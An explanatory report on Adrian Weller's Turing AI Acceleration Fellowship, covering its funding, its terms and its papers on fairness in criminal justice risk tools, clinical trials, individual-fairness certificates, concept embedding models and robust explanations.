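# Adrian Weller's Turing AI Fellowship on trustworthy machine learning

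## The award: money, terms, promises and team

Adrian Weller's Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship is a five-year UK government research award for work on trustworthy machine learning. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by people. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, announced the award and fourteen others on 27 November 2020. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UKRI, runs the scheme, and Weller's grant number is EP/V025279/1. The award funds research on the fairness, interpretability and robustness of machine learning systems, with criminal justice and healthcare as the intended areas of use.

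Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He previously held senior positions in finance. His first papers, from 2013 onward, are about graphical models, which represent the probabilities of many linked variables as a network. Exact calculation is often too slow, so researchers use approximations. In 2014 Weller and three colleagues studied when and how a popular one, the Bethe approximation, goes wrong. By 2018 he was also publishing on how people judge the fairness of criminal risk prediction, so the fellowship paid for a line of work he had already begun.

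### The scheme

The award belongs to a £46 million programme, which UKRI traces to the 2018 budget and a government review of the UK's AI industry. According to the government's page, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the programme aimed to retain, attract and develop AI researchers, and it had three strands. The Alan Turing Institute ran the first round in 2019, with five fellows. The Acceleration Fellowships followed in 2020, for fifteen mid-career researchers who the government hoped would be among the world's best within five years. The World-Leading Researcher Fellowships went to people who had already reached that level. Five researchers received one in October 2021, and a further £20 million from the government paid for two more in 2023 and three in 2024.

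Weller has held two similar titles. The EPSRC grant made him a Turing AI Fellow, or in full a Turing AI Acceleration Fellow. He has also been a Turing Fellow, a title the Alan Turing Institute gives to researchers it attaches to one of its own themes. A biography that calls him a Turing Fellow therefore refers to his place at the institute. The University of Cambridge's *Turing Fellows announced*, for example, reports that one Cambridge academic joined under the theme "Fundamental AI". *Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence (AI), Alan Turing Institute*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes Weller as a Turing Fellow leading work on safe and ethical AI.

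### How much money, and for how long

UKRI published a total of £20 million for all fifteen awards but no individual sums, and the exact value of Weller's grant remains unconfirmed. An even split would give each fellow about £1.33 million. The original call, as summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Turing artificial intelligence acceleration fellowships* (2019), offered up to £18 million for 10 to 15 fellowships, or an average of up to £1.2 million each for fifteen fellows and £1.8 million each for ten.

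UKRI reported an additional £2.3 million from a separate programme for the mathematical sciences, because some applications concentrated on fundamental mathematics. Adding that to the £18 million gives £20.3 million, so the £20 million headline figure probably includes it. If the £2.3 million came on top of the £20 million instead, the average rises to about £1.49 million. UKRI did not name the fellows whose work attracted the extra money.

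Ivan Tyukin, then at the University of Leicester, won a fellowship in the same round for AI systems with provable guarantees. UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship* record lists its value as £1,463,403. A fair guess for Weller's award is between £1.2 million and £1.5 million, though EPSRC did not have to divide the money evenly.

Awards in the World-Leading Researcher strand were more than twice as large as Acceleration awards. The University of Oxford reports £3,063,356 for Philip Torr, who works on making deep neural networks more robust, and £3,625,312 for Michael Wooldridge. Oxford added £300,000 per fellow from a central fund and £100,000 from the fellow's division. Those sums were meant to build a research centre around each fellow. An average Acceleration award, at roughly £267,000 a year, pays for a small team, so it makes sense to judge Weller's results on that scale.

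By the time of the announcement, outside partners had promised the fifteen fellows a total of more than £10 million. Part of this was in kind (staff time, data or access to facilities). UKRI did not break the total down by fellow.

The start and end dates of EP/V025279/1 are also unconfirmed. Tyukin's fellowship began on 1 January 2021, moved with him to King's College London in February 2022 and ended on 31 December 2025. If Weller's ran on the same calendar, it ended then too, but his web page, dated 15 July 2026, still lists him as holding the fellowship. The award may have started later or been extended, or that statement may be out of date. Whether the award has formally ended is therefore uncertain, but a five-year grant announced in November 2020 is at or near its close by the end of 2026.

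### How EPSRC chose the fellows and what it asked of them

Universities were advertising the call by the end of October 2019. Applicants submitted an outline by 18 February 2020, and those shortlisted wrote a full proposal and then had an interview. To keep numbers down, EPSRC let each organisation put forward no more than four people, so universities first had to choose among their own applicants. At the University of Bath, according to its *Turing Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Fellowship* notice, academics had until 12 December 2019 to submit a one-page summary, and the university picked its candidates within a week. Each university also had to submit a statement on how inclusive its selection had been. Cambridge had two of the fifteen fellows, Weller and José Miguel Hernández Lobato, who designs molecules with machine learning.

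The scheme targeted a narrow range of career stages. Vivienne Blackstone's *Turing AI Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), the guidance that accompanied the call, discouraged most early-career researchers from applying because they would lack the experience to become world leaders in five years. It also excluded anyone whose peers already regarded them as world-leading. Applicants could hold any job title, including professor. They did not need a publication record, because EPSRC hoped to attract people from industry and would consider software, patents and datasets.

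Several of the terms bear on how to read Weller's output:

- **Time.** A fellow had to give the award at least half of their working time, and EPSRC expected the share to fall to at most half by the final year, so that the fellow could build up other projects. The Bath notice says the fellowship should be the holder's "main identity". Weller's posts at the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, including his advisory work for government, fit within these terms.
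- **Subject.** Most of the research had to tackle problems of method and theory in AI. Real problems could motivate it, but applying established techniques to a new field did not qualify.
- **Partners.** Fellows were to work with businesses or other outside organisations, in the UK or abroad. The relationships did not have to exist at the time of application, although Blackstone asked for evidence of early contact where possible.
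- **Planning.** Applicants asked for five years of money but needed detailed costs only for the first two. For the rest they explained how they had arrived at the total. A fellow could therefore change course as the field moved.

EPSRC also expected universities to give each fellow "significant tangible support", beyond what a standard fellowship would attract. The scheme's stated goals concern the fellow's standing, the training of other researchers and the movement of people between universities and industry. Impact outside research was a secondary selection criterion. A fellow could meet all these terms without any court or hospital adopting a system that came out of the work.

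### What Weller promised

UKRI's summary of Weller's project, "Trustworthy Machine Learning", starts with the risks that machine learning systems embed unfair biases and create new vulnerabilities. Weller promised to develop "new theory and practical algorithms" for deploying such systems in a way that deserves trust, focusing on fairness, interpretability and robustness. A system is trustworthy in this sense when someone can establish these three properties well enough to justify relying on it.

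**Fairness** is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. It has several formal definitions, and they can conflict. Suppose a bail tool labels defendants as high or low risk of arrest before trial. In group A, 50 of every 100 defendants would be arrested if released; in group B, 20 of every 100. In both groups the tool catches 80% of the people who would be arrested and wrongly flags 20% of those who would not. Its error rates are equal, and on one common definition that makes it fair. Now count the people with a high-risk label:

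| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of high-risk labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Group B | 16 | 16 | 50% |

A judge who reads the label the same way for everyone will detain people from group B on much weaker evidence. The tool is therefore unfair under a second common definition, which requires the label to mean the same thing for each group. As long as the tool raises some false alarms and the underlying rates differ, equal error rates rule out equally reliable labels, and better engineering can't change that. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more in a bail hearing, and can't do so by mathematics alone.

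**Interpretability** is the degree to which a person can understand why a model gave its output. For example, a defendant might get a high risk score because the court's database wrongly lists a hearing missed by someone else with the same name. The defence lawyer can get the record corrected if they and the judge can see that the missed hearing raised the score, but the mistake stands if they see only the score. In a University of Cambridge article on public confidence in AI, *In tech we trust*, Weller argued that criminal justice needs explanations "to check that appropriate process was followed, and to enable meaningful challenge".

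**Robustness** is the degree to which a model keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those it was trained on. A model might learn to find tumours reliably in scans from one hospital. A second hospital has similar patients but another make of scanner, which produces slightly brighter images, and the model starts to miss tumours that a radiologist would catch. The model relied on a feature of the first scanner's images, and tests at the first hospital could not have revealed this.

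Weller also promised to study how the three properties interact, because improving one can worsen another. A bail tool that treats two groups alike in one city may stop doing so in a city with a different population, which is a failure of both fairness and robustness. Explanations can also mislead. In 2020, Weller and three colleagues published a paper on models trained so that several explanation methods fail to reveal their unfairness. An auditor relying on those methods would approve an unfair model.

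The plan was to ground this work in particular settings and involve practitioners there. UKRI said criminal justice and healthcare were chosen because both have "high stakes decisions and clear outcome goals". "Clear outcome goals" describes diagnosis better than bail. A biopsy can often settle whether a patient had cancer, but a court can't check its prediction about a defendant it detains, because it never sees how they would have behaved on release.

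As worded, Weller's commitments were to "examine applications" in the two fields and engage with the people who work there, but not to put a tool into a courtroom or clinic. In the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows*, he said the fellowship would "help build the foundations" for trustworthy deployment. This matches the call, whose first priority was new methods. The announcements cite the hope that machine learning would make judicial decisions more consistent and improve patients' outcomes as a reason for the research, but they set no target or date.

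### The team, and which papers belong to the grant

In an undated recruitment notice, Weller advertised for research assistants, research associates and a senior research associate to work on trustworthy machine learning at Cambridge. The notice does not mention the grant, but it lists the same three themes and two fields of application as the fellowship. It also includes the performance of "human-machine teams", which the 2020 announcements leave out. A doctor advised by a model may do better or worse than either would alone, so testing only the model reveals little about what will happen to patients.

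As of July 2026, Weller's page lists eight PhD students, two of whom he supervises jointly with other academics, and eight former members of the group. Miri Zilka, who works on algorithmic tools in criminal justice, and Umang Bhatt, who works on AI for high-stakes decisions, now hold faculty posts at Cambridge. Bhatt first went to New York University and the Alan Turing Institute. Katie Collins is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Weiyang Liu at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Julius von Kügelgen at ETH Zurich. Vihari Piratla went to Google DeepMind, Valerii Likhosherstov to the driverless-car firm Waymo and Matthew Ashman to the investment firm Citadel.

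This is a respectable list for a scheme that aimed to train future talent and encourage people to move between universities and industry. It is weaker evidence that the scheme met its aim of building up AI research in Britain, since only two of the eight are clearly at a British university.

The fellowship may not have funded all of these people. Weller's page does not list who funded whom, and several members of the group had their own funding. Isaac Reid and von Kügelgen won fellowships from Google, Juyeon Heo from Apple and Yanzhi Chen from Qualcomm, while Bhatt had support from J.P. Morgan and Mozilla. According to CSaP's *Dr Miri Zilka*, Zilka won a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship, due to start in May 2022, to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing risk in causal models. Weller also has other support for work on the same subjects. He is on the team for RAI UK's *PROBabLE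 Futures*, a project on AI in law enforcement led by Marion Oswald of Northumbria University and paid for from a different funding stream.

The papers present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Weller's list for 2023 alone has about thirty full conference papers. Some directly address the fellowship's themes, such as a study of how disparities build up through the criminal justice system. Others, on image generation or faster ways of computing on networks, have little or no connection to the promises of 2020. Most of the papers have several authors from more than one institution, and the acknowledgements often list several funders together. In a typical one, Weller names the fellowship, the Alan Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Trust in a single sentence, without saying what each paid for.

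The only practical way to tell whether the fellowship supported a paper is to check the paper's acknowledgements. In the following sections, a paper counts as an acknowledged output of the fellowship if its acknowledgements name grant EP/V025279/1, and the discussion of each paper states whether they do. This test is imperfect because an author may thank a grant that paid for a small part of the work, or forget to thank one that paid for most of it. But it relies on what the researchers themselves declared, which is better evidence than a paper's subject or date.

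New schemes with other purposes now use the Turing AI name. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced twenty more fellows with over £39 million of government money. Seventeen are Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellows, experts in other disciplines who are taking up AI, and three are Global Fellows, whom the scheme is bringing to the UK from abroad.

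## Fairness research in criminal justice and healthcare

Weller and colleagues published four papers on fairness in 2022 and 2023 that are relevant to the fellowship's promised work. Two deal with criminal justice, one with clinical trials, and one with a mathematical guarantee that could apply in either field. All except the mathematical paper list the grant in their acknowledgements.

### How unequal enforcement reaches a risk score

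Courts and probation services in much of the US, and in England and Wales, use risk assessment tools when deciding on bail, sentences and supervision. A typical tool awards points for a person's age and criminal record, and the total represents the person's estimated chance of offending again. Nobody can observe all offending, so developers build and test these tools on arrests or convictions. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of this substitution in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*.

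Police learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when officers discover it themselves, as they often do with drug possession and drink-driving. Officers then choose between an arrest, a fine and a warning. Where police patrol and whom they stop therefore affect who gets a record. That record raises the person's risk score, and developers later check the score against new arrests by the same police.

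Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half the people commit 10 drug offences and half commit 20. Police make an arrest for one in ten offences in group A and two in ten in group B. A tool gives each person one point per arrest.

| | Offences | Arrests (and score) in group A | Arrests (and score) in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter offenders | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavier offenders | 20 | 2 | 4 |

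If everyone carries on as before, the scores predict the next period's arrests perfectly. An auditor who compares people with equal numbers of arrests will pair group A's heavier offenders with group B's lighter ones, see that both score 2, and find no bias. If the auditor could instead compare people who offend equally, they would find that group B's scores are double group A's.

Zilka and colleagues made both comparisons with court records from Harris County, Texas. The records give each person a unique identifier, so the researchers could reconstruct individual histories from 1992 to 2012. They sampled 10,000 people and used published formulas to calculate four scores for each. Two scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool. The third comes from Virginia's pretrial tool, and the fourth from version 3 of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) from England and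 Wales. None of the scores uses race as an input.

The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex, age band and arrest history. Then they estimated how many offences had not led to arrest. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives total offences, so 100 arrests at a rate of 10% imply 1,000 offences, 900 of them missing from the records. They took arrest rates from two national surveys. In one, people report their own drug offences and drink-driving, and in the other, victims report property crime and violence. No survey shows which individuals in Harris County committed the missing offences, so the researchers distributed them at random among people of the same race, sex and age, giving more to those with past arrests for the same offence. Finally, they matched people again, this time on both arrests and simulated offences.

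The table shows how much higher Black people scored than matched white people, in percentage points of each score's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| OGRS, version 3 | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.76 | 10.72 |

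The Virginia scores in this sample run from 0 to 5, so the largest gap is about half a point on average. That could matter a great deal, but mostly to people near a cut-off. The gaps generally grew more for men than for women, because the difference in arrest rates between Black and white people is larger among men.

The second column depends on strong assumptions. The researchers assumed that people who already have an arrest record committed all of a group's estimated offences; when they estimated that share from data, the gaps were slightly smaller. No public data show how closely past arrests track hidden offending, so they tried several values, and the gap persisted. National arrest rates may also be wrong for one Texas county. When the researchers multiplied the Black arrest rates by five as a test, the largest gap rose to 18.22 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much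 better established than its size. The study found no reliable effect in either direction for Hispanic people, because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate their arrest rates.

Differences in risk scores between groups also do not necessarily lead to differences in sentencing. Zilka and colleagues cite research on Virginia judges which found that adopting a risk tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and found no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. They recommend that designers give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest may vary widely between groups, and that evaluators take account of local policing.

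Weller's acknowledgement names EP/V025279/1, so this is an acknowledged output of the fellowship.

### What tools the UK uses, and who checks them

The OGRS result is weak evidence about Britain, because it comes from Texan records and American arrest rates. To study British tools in the same way, researchers would first need to know which ones are in use. In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) tried to identify those used in England and Wales. They searched government websites, published reports, news articles and answers to freedom of information requests, and talked to police officers. They covered databases, analysis software and risk prediction, but left out facial recognition and number plate readers.

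They found algorithmic aids at almost every decision point between patrol and prison, including these:

| Decision | Tool | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Where to patrol | iHotSpot, Metropolitan Police | Predicts each day's crime hotspots |
| Whether to investigate | Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, Kent Police | Estimates from eight answers whether a minor assault or public order case is solvable |
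| Whether to charge | Harm Assessment Risk Tool, Durham Constabulary | Identifies medium-risk suspects, who avoid a charge if they complete a four-month programme |
| What sentence to pass | OGRS, in reports by the probation service | Estimates the chance of proven reoffending within one and two years |
| Prison security level | Digital categorisation service | Suggests a category, which staff can change |

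Prosecutors were an exception, as the Crown Prosecution Service made its charging decisions without algorithms and had published no plans to predict risk or the success of a case.

The researchers could not find much of the information they wanted. They knew of no complete list of tools, and some on their own list may no longer have been in use. Police forces could introduce a tool without a pilot, and those that ran pilots often did not publish the results. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police had used and then dropped PredPol, an American program that predicts where crime will happen. Avon and Somerset Police said their analytics supported better decisions, but the researchers could not tell whether or how the force measured this.

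It was also unclear who had to check that a tool worked. Police and government bodies often said that a person makes the final decision, but this is no safeguard if the person can't test the tool's advice. The prison tool, for example, draws on intelligence reports that neither staff nor prisoners can easily verify. The rules make a local manager responsible for ensuring that its decisions are unbiased, but Zilka and colleagues doubt that local managers are equipped to do so. Some police forces consult ethics committees, often made up of volunteers, who may see a project only after the force has spent heavily on it. In a 2020 case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that a force must satisfy itself that its software has no unacceptable racial or sexual bias. A supplier's claim of commercial secrecy does not remove that duty.

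Checking one tool at a time can also miss problems. If a prediction program sends more officers to one neighbourhood, people who live there will be arrested more often, and a sentencing tool that was accurate before will start to overestimate their risk. The same mechanism appears in the Texas study, but here software causes the unequal enforcement.

The paper proposes a clear governance structure, with a body that helps agencies choose or build tools and ensures they are tested before use. It also proposes publishing test results unless security concerns prevent it, and letting independent researchers examine the systems where possible. In the same year, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended an independent body, legislation on standards and a stronger role for local ethics committees. The two sets of proposals overlap considerably, but this does not show that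 the paper influenced the committee.

Parts of the 2022 survey are now out of date. It covered the Metropolitan Police's gangs violence matrix, a database that rated suspected gang members red, amber or green, which the force stopped using in February 2024. The survey also listed legal limits on fully automated decisions in law enforcement among the safeguards on risk prediction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened those limits but kept tighter ones for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity.

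Of the four papers, this one has the strongest link to the fellowship because both Zilka and Weller acknowledge grant EP/V025279/1. This indicates that the grant supported Zilka's work as well as Weller's.

### A guarantee for individuals when the population changes

Both criminal justice papers ask how a tool treats groups. Individual fairness requires instead that a model give similar people similar outputs. Formally, let d(x, x′) measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let f(x) be the model's output for person x. The model is individually fair, for chosen limits δ and ε, if

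|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε whenever d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

A developer can check whether a model treats similar people alike around each person in a dataset, but the result may not hold for other people. For example, a lending model's output might barely change with income except near $30,000, where it jumps. The model would treat similar applicants alike on average in a rich state, where few earn close to that amount, but in a poorer state, where many do, it would give very different answers to nearly identical applicants.

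*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) introduces a certificate for this problem. It bounds the largest difference in output that the model can produce within distance δ of a person, averaged over the population. The certificate guarantees that this average stays below ε in the original population and in every other population within distance γ of it. The distance between two populations is roughly how far people's characteristics would have to shift, on average, to turn one into the other. Because the guarantee covers only an average, the differences for a minority of people could still be much larger than ε.

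The calculation proceeds in stages:

1. Draw a box around each person that contains everyone within distance δ. The box also takes in some people who are further away, which makes the result more cautious.
2. Pass the box's upper and lower limits through the neural network, layer by layer. This yields a range that must contain every output for people in the box, and it is far cheaper than testing them one by one.
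3. Allow for a change of population by enlarging the boxes. The total enlargement has a budget set by γ, and an optimiser looks for the way of spending it that produces the largest average difference. The problem has a shape that lets the optimiser approach the true maximum instead of getting stuck at a lesser one.

Because each approximation is conservative, the result is a valid upper limit for the sample. A formula then gives the margin of error from using a sample instead of the whole population. The researchers used 1,000 people in most tests, which gives a margin of about 0.043 at 95% confidence.

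They also used the calculation in training, penalising a model for differences the calculation could not rule out. These results are for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, using US census data with gender as the protected attribute. A certified difference of 1 guarantees nothing, because outputs run from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Accuracy | Certified average difference |
|---|---|---|
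| Remove gender from the data | 82.0% | 1.000 |
| SenSR, an earlier fairness method | 78.2% | 0.995 |
| Penalty for the original population only | 77.1% | 0.130 |
| Strictest penalty, covering changed populations | 72.5% | 0.042 |

Deleting gender gave the highest accuracy but provided no guarantee. The strictest method reduced accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on this task, 8.5 on predicting employment and 4.0 on predicting health insurance. Its best certified value, 0.042, is no larger than the sampling margin, so a user would need more data before relying on it.

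The researchers also trained models on Californians and tested them on people from other states. Their upper limits held but were somewhat loose. Training a network of 4,096 neurons took less than an hour on a laptop, and Wicker and colleagues report a more than hundredfold gain in scale over earlier guarantees. They acknowledge that deployed models may be larger still, and the limits loosen as networks grow. Users must also estimate γ in advance, and the certificate does not cover a population that turns out to be further away than estimated.

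A more basic objection is that someone has to choose d, the measure of who counts as similar. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, call this a "required normative choice" that is hard to formalise even in well-studied settings. Wicker and colleagues take the measure as given. In their experiments they learn it from data with SenSR, which discounts differences between people that are associated with the protected attribute. This is workable, but someone still has to decide which attributes to protect and which remaining differences are legitimate. In the two-group example above, the tool would be certified as perfectly fair if the measure treated people with equal arrests as similar, but not if it compared actual offending. Wicker and colleagues do say that individual fairness is only one aspect of a full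 evaluation.

The paper has no acknowledgements section, so it does not count as an acknowledged output. Its subject fits the fellowship closely, but none of its experiments uses criminal justice or clinical data.

### Where unfairness enters a clinical trial

The trials paper, by Chien and colleagues, reviews where machine learning might help or do harm in a clinical trial, from recruitment to the use of the results.

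Unfairness in clinical trials can begin with the rules on who may join. Vaccine trials have usually excluded pregnant women, even though unborn children would benefit most from a vaccine against the Zika virus. Other patients are eligible but can't afford the travel or time off work. Patients from ethnic minorities are about as willing as others to take part, yet doctors invite them far less often. Who takes part also affects people outside the trials, because Medicare, the US public insurer for the elderly, uses heart trials to decide which treatments to cover. Participants in those trials were 60.1 years old on average and 75.4% were men, compared with 74.7 years and 48.1% for Medicare's members.

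Fairness also matters in deciding who gets which treatment. In one trial, researchers gave the drug zidovudine to 239 pregnant women with HIV and a placebo to 238. Sixteen newborns in the first group and 52 in the second tested positive for the virus. Researchers later calculated that an adaptive trial, which moves patients towards the better treatment as results come in, could have saved 11 newborns without significant loss of efficiency. Machine learning methods can make these adjustments, but they raise another fairness problem because people who enrol late have a better chance of getting the superior treatment than people who enrol early. Some of these methods also make it harder to show statistically that a treatment works.

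Problems can also arise during a trial. Patients differ in the side effects they will accept, and some who dislike random allocation drop out or refuse to join. Those who remain may then differ from the patients who will eventually take the drug.

Software that matches patients to trials could widen recruitment. One hospital study found that IBM's Watson system raised average monthly enrolment in breast cancer trials by 80%. But a model trained on past records to predict who is likely to join will also reflect whom doctors chose to ask. Chien and colleagues describe a similar error in a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a measure of ill health. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Risk tools in criminal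 justice make the same kind of error when they use arrest records as a measure of crime.

Weller is the only one of the six authors who acknowledges the fellowship grant, EP/V025279/1. A partnership between EPSRC, Microsoft and Cambridge supported Chien, the lead author. The paper is an acknowledged output of the fellowship, which probably paid for a small part of it.

### Use by courts, police and health bodies

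None of the four papers reports that a court, police force or health body has adopted its methods or recommendations. Weller's web page, dated July 2026, does not mention any adoption either. These sources could have missed it, since the papers came out soon after the research and the teams behind the Texas study and the certificate made their code public. The page lists a 2025 paper on a pilot scheme for certifying AI systems, but the pilot was in the financial industry.

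Practitioners contributed to the research, as Weller had promised. Police officers supplied information for the UK survey, and a detective sergeant commented on it. Two researchers at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit co-wrote the trials paper.

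## Research on interpretability, robustness and human use of AI

Much of the group's work on interpretability and robustness, the fellowship's other two themes, consists of new ways to build and train neural networks. The group has also increasingly studied how people work with AI systems. Four papers published between 2022 and 2025 cover this range, and all four acknowledge the fellowship's grant, EP/V025279/1.

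### Models that a person can correct

A neural network that identifies birds from photographs turns pixels into a species name through calculations that people cannot interpret. A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, works in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are features people have names for, such as "white wings", and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A birdwatcher who notices that the wing colour is wrong can correct it, and the model then recalculates the species. A radiologist could do the same with "lung lesion" in a model that reads chest X-rays.

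In the original design, each concept is a single number between 0 and 1, and the final step receives no other information about the image. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this limit in *Concept Embedding Models*. They asked models to identify the exact combination of eight yes-or-no attributes in celebrity photographs, which gives 256 possible answers, but supplied only six of the attributes as concepts. Six correct answers still leave four possible combinations, so a model that passes on nothing else has to guess among them.

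Their solution is to represent each concept with an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more detail. For each concept, the model computes two embeddings from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and blends the two:

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

The final step predicts the label from the blended embeddings of all the concepts. Suppose that for "white wings" c⁺ is (4, 1), c⁻ is (0, 3) and p is 0.1. The blend is (0.4, 2.8), which is close to c⁻, the "absent" version. If an expert sees white wings and sets p to 1, the blend becomes (4, 1) and the model recalculates the species. The researchers also made such corrections at random during training, with a 25% chance for each concept, so that the model would learn to respond to them.

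The table gives accuracy on three of the five tests. In the geometry test, the model must predict whether two hidden arrows point in roughly the same direction, and the two concepts give only a rough direction for each arrow.

| Test | Network without concepts | One number per concept | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry: two answers, two concepts | 97.6% | 48.2% | 97.1% |
| Birds: 200 species, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
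| Faces: 256 combinations, six concepts | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

With one number per concept, the model did no better than a coin toss on the geometry test. The advantage of embeddings over single numbers is less certain for birds, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. An earlier remedy, which adds extra numbers not tied to any concept, was almost as accurate on faces (30.2%). But correcting its concept predictions had little effect, because the final step could rely on the extra numbers instead.

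Concept embeddings improve accuracy but are harder to interpret. Within the embedding for "white wings", birds of the same species cluster together, so the embedding carries information that its name does not describe. A person can read the probability p but not the embedding's 16 numbers. The researchers measured interpretability by how cleanly a model's internal representation separates images that have a concept from those that do not. On birds, concept embeddings scored 86.1 out of 100, but the network trained without any concepts scored 82.1, higher than the 80.8 for the model with one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because some concepts occur only in particular species. A high score therefore does not establish that a person can understand the model.

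On the face images, corrections helped models that use concept embeddings far more than models that represent each concept as a single number. On the bird images, where the concepts describe each species fully, single-number models tended to improve more when corrections were right but got worse faster when they were wrong. The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by copying the right answer, or deliberately a wrong one, from the dataset, so no people took part in these tests.

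In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues, including Weller and Espinosa Zarlenga, objected that research on these models usually assumes that people are always certain and correct, when they are often unsure. Even an expert can't be sure of the shape of a bird's tail if a branch hides it. They recruited 89 people online, each to describe 28 features of two birds, which produced 4,984 annotations. Participants could divide their belief between options, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. This paper also names the grant.

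People tended to rate likely features as too likely and unlikely ones as too unlikely. When the researchers fed these answers to concept embedding models, some answers improved the prediction and others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the lost performance, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training made performance worse. The test was harder than ordinary use because the models usually misidentified about half of the chosen photographs. The participants were online workers, so the study does not show how large the problem would be with radiologists, but it does show that letting a person correct a model is not a safeguard in itself.

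### Explanations that survive small changes

Concept models make the explanation part of the prediction. Many other methods explain a trained network by calculating gradients. An input's gradient measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly, and these methods present inputs with large gradients as important.

These explanations can be fragile. Suppose a lender puts income and age on scales from 0 to 1 and approves anyone who scores above 0.5 on this formula:

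score = income + 5 × max(0, age − 0.5)

| | Income | Age | Score | Gradient for income | Gradient for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 1 | 0 |
| Second applicant | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.605 | 1 | 5 |

The two applicants are almost identical and both get the loan, but in the explanations, age is irrelevant for the first and five times as important as income for the second. An auditor looking for age discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two files. A dishonest lender could also make tiny changes to the inputs or the model until the explanation no longer suggested discrimination.

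Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a way to limit how far an explanation can move. The user first chooses how much the inputs may vary. For each input i, the fragility of the explanation is then

δᵢ = largest gradient within that range − smallest gradient within that range.

In the lending example, if age can range from 0.49 to 0.51, its gradient can be 0 or 5, so δ is 5. If age can range from 0.40 to 0.42, the gradient is always 0, so δ is 0 and no change within that range can alter the explanation.

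Nobody can test every input in the range for a real network, so the method passes upper and lower limits forward through the network, layer by layer, as the fairness certificate also does. It then passes limits backward through the calculation that produces the gradients. This gives a range for each gradient that must contain every possible value, though it may be wider than necessary. The whole process takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions. If every explanation within the ranges is far enough from the one an attacker wants, the network is certified against any attack within the chosen limits. The same calculation covers small changes to the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

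Wicker and colleagues also added the sum of the δ values, as a penalty, to the loss that a network minimises during training. This makes the network respond almost linearly to small changes. If the penalty is too strong, the network becomes a linear model and loses the flexibility that made it useful.

The researchers tested the method on two financial datasets, handwritten digits and three sets of medical images. It was the only training method they tried that produced certificates on all six. Accuracy did not drop on the financial data, but it fell by 3% for pneumonia X-rays, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood cells. The share of blood cell images with a certified explanation, however, rose from 0% to 73%. A hospital would struggle to justify such a loss of accuracy for steadier explanations, although the researchers think further tuning could reduce it.

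In an experiment on fairness, the team altered training labels to make models biased, then checked whether the gradients exposed the bias. Explanations from the specially trained networks revealed reliance on the sensitive attribute much more readily than those from other networks. This partly addresses the problem of concealed unfairness that Weller and colleagues raised in 2020. The team warns, however, that such explanations should supplement, not replace, a full fairness evaluation.

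The method has only worked on small networks. The medical images were 28 pixels square, and the calculation can't handle pooling or batch normalisation, two standard components of image networks. In large networks the ranges become too wide to be useful. For the medical images, the certificates cover changes of up to 2.5% in each weight, so they don't protect against someone who retrains the model more heavily. They also guarantee only that an explanation is stable, and a stable explanation can still mean nothing to a doctor. No doctors or lenders used the explanations in the experiments.

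Weller thanks the fellowship for this work, along with the Leverhulme Trust and a second EPSRC grant that he shares with Wicker.

### Training a model out of its shortcuts

A model with stable explanations can still rely on a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives the right answer for most of the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a tumour detector might depend on the brightness of images from one scanner.

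Language models also learn shortcuts. In one standard task, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. In the training data, the answer is usually "yes" for pairs that share many words, so a model can do well by counting shared words. A model that does this will wrongly predict that "the nurse called the patient" implies "the patient called the nurse".

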